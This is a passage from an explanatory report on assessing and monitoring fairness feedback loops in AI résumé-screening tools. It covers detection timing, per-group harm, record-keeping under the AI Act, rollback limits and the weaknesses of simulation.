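*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) rates a hazard by its impact and its likelihood. A high-impact hazard that is likely to recur counts as a high risk, or as a critical one if it is built into the process. The researchers first tried the method on an invented recruitment process with an AI screening step, where three analysts found eight hazards, including recruiters' overreliance on the AI. Participants in the researchers' focus groups pointed out that the ratings are subjective.

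These two ratings are not enough to assess a feedback loop, because its impact can change with every retraining. Its size should be measured as the largest gap expected over the system's planned life. She and colleagues suggest measuring the average and maximum increase in unfairness, and how quickly the system becomes biased. Chance fluctuations also affect the maximum, so it should be based on many runs rather than the worst one.

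A loop's speed matters mainly relative to how soon someone would notice its effects. Suppose the employer interviews 20% of locally trained applicants and 16% of foreign-trained ones, a relative gap of 20%. By the formula used for holdout groups, it needs about 1,440 applicants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If 100 foreign-trained people apply each month, collecting that many takes over 14 months. With monthly retraining and a gain of 1.2, the gap would reach 20% after four months, long before the employer could expect to detect it. With yearly retraining, the employer would have time to respond.

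Restoring an earlier model can reverse the scores within minutes, but it does not bring back people who have stopped applying, give rejected applicants the jobs they missed, or remove the affected records from the database. Deaths that result from a hospital loop are irreversible in a stronger sense, so even a small chance of them may justify keeping the model unchanged.

The provider must also check who is harmed, because an average can hide harm to a particular group. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a study of 4 million applications that one company's tool had screened for 150 employers. The researchers found no violation of the four-fifths rule when they pooled all the jobs, but when they looked at each job separately, 26% of Black applicants had applied to at least one where the tool's recommendations broke the rule to their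 disadvantage. Comparing groups can also miss unfair treatment of individuals. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports a simulated job centre in which a biased model reduced inequality between two groups but was unfair to individual jobseekers.

### What to record, and when to stop

Since "as far as possible" in the AI Act has no number attached, the record has to show what the provider considered acceptable and why. It should contain:

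- the diagram, including links that the provider left out or could not sign
- the estimated range for each link, with the evidence for it
- the simulation code, its settings and the results of the no-effect comparison
- the groups and outcomes compared, and the largest acceptable gap
- the retraining schedule and the data that each version may use
- the limits that trigger a pause or a return to an earlier version, and the person who can order it
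- the date of the next review, and changes that would require an earlier one, such as a new kind of customer

A small employer's live interview rates are too noisy to be the only trigger. The provider can also test every new version on the same 500 pairs of résumés, with each pair differing only in where the applicant trained, and apply the employer's usual cut-off. This test can't predict a loop, but it can show a change between versions before anyone uses the new one.

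For the hiring tool, the limits might be these:

| What the provider sees | Illustrative limit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on the fixed résumé pairs | Over 10% larger than in the assessed version | Withhold the new version and pause retraining |
| Strength of the link from scores to interviews | Above 1.25 | Pause retraining and repeat the assessment |
| Applicants with no recorded outcome | Over twice the expected share | Pause retraining until someone explains it |
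| Gap in live interview rates | 15% | Return to the last acceptable version and investigate |

With a gain of 1.2, the first limit would stop the loop at the first retraining, when the gap rose from 10% to 12%. The 15% limit will sometimes cause a false alarm, but using an older version for a few weeks usually does little harm.

Returning to an earlier version works only if the provider has kept that version, its training data and a list of the records created since. If those records go into the next retraining, the gap may come back. The employer also needs a fallback, such as screening without scores, in case no earlier version is acceptable. The questionnaire by Punzi and colleagues gives automated alerts, version control and fallback mechanisms as examples of evidence a provider could document, but leaves the provider to set the limits.

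### Where the method can fail

A simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) simulates a model that learns partly from its own labels while applicants adapt to it. Under one retraining rule, the gap between two groups eventually disappeared because the model accepted everybody. Under another, the system stabilised but the gap remained. When each group had a different rule, the gap could disappear partway through and then return. Someone who tried only one rule, or stopped the simulation too early, could have reached the opposite conclusion about whether the gap would last.

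Human responses are the hardest part to get right. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) argues that modelling users realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender, and instead uses simulated users designed to test extreme cases. Such cases help show whether a loop could run away, but not how likely that is. The experiment with biased hiring recommendations has a similar limit, since a simulated AI and a short task can't establish how often a particular company's recruiters will follow its tool's recommendations after a year.

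A loop may also appear only once many organisations use the same system. While one employer uses the résumé tool, the people it rejects can get jobs elsewhere and return with more experience, which dampens the loop. If most employers use it, rejected people have fewer chances to do so. In the study described by Stanford HAI, people who applied for several jobs were rejected for all of them more often than independent decisions would predict. No single employer could have discovered this pattern from its own records. The researchers did not find it in an earlier study that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, but real applicants may differ more in quality than the ones in that study, which could explain part of the contrast. The findings also concern rejections at one stage, not changes over successive retrainings.

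No published study appears to have forecast a loop before release and then compared the forecast with what happened in the same system. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) acknowledges that researchers often simulate because they have no access to live platforms. In the nearest comparisons, which involve different systems, the Netflix experiment and Jabri's policing study both found effects contrary to what earlier simulations had predicted or assumed.

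Providers could start to address this by recording their projections before release and checking them after each retraining. If the provider of the résumé tool had projected a gap of 6% to 12% after the first retraining but measured 15% with the fixed résumé pairs, it would know that at least one of its estimates was wrong.
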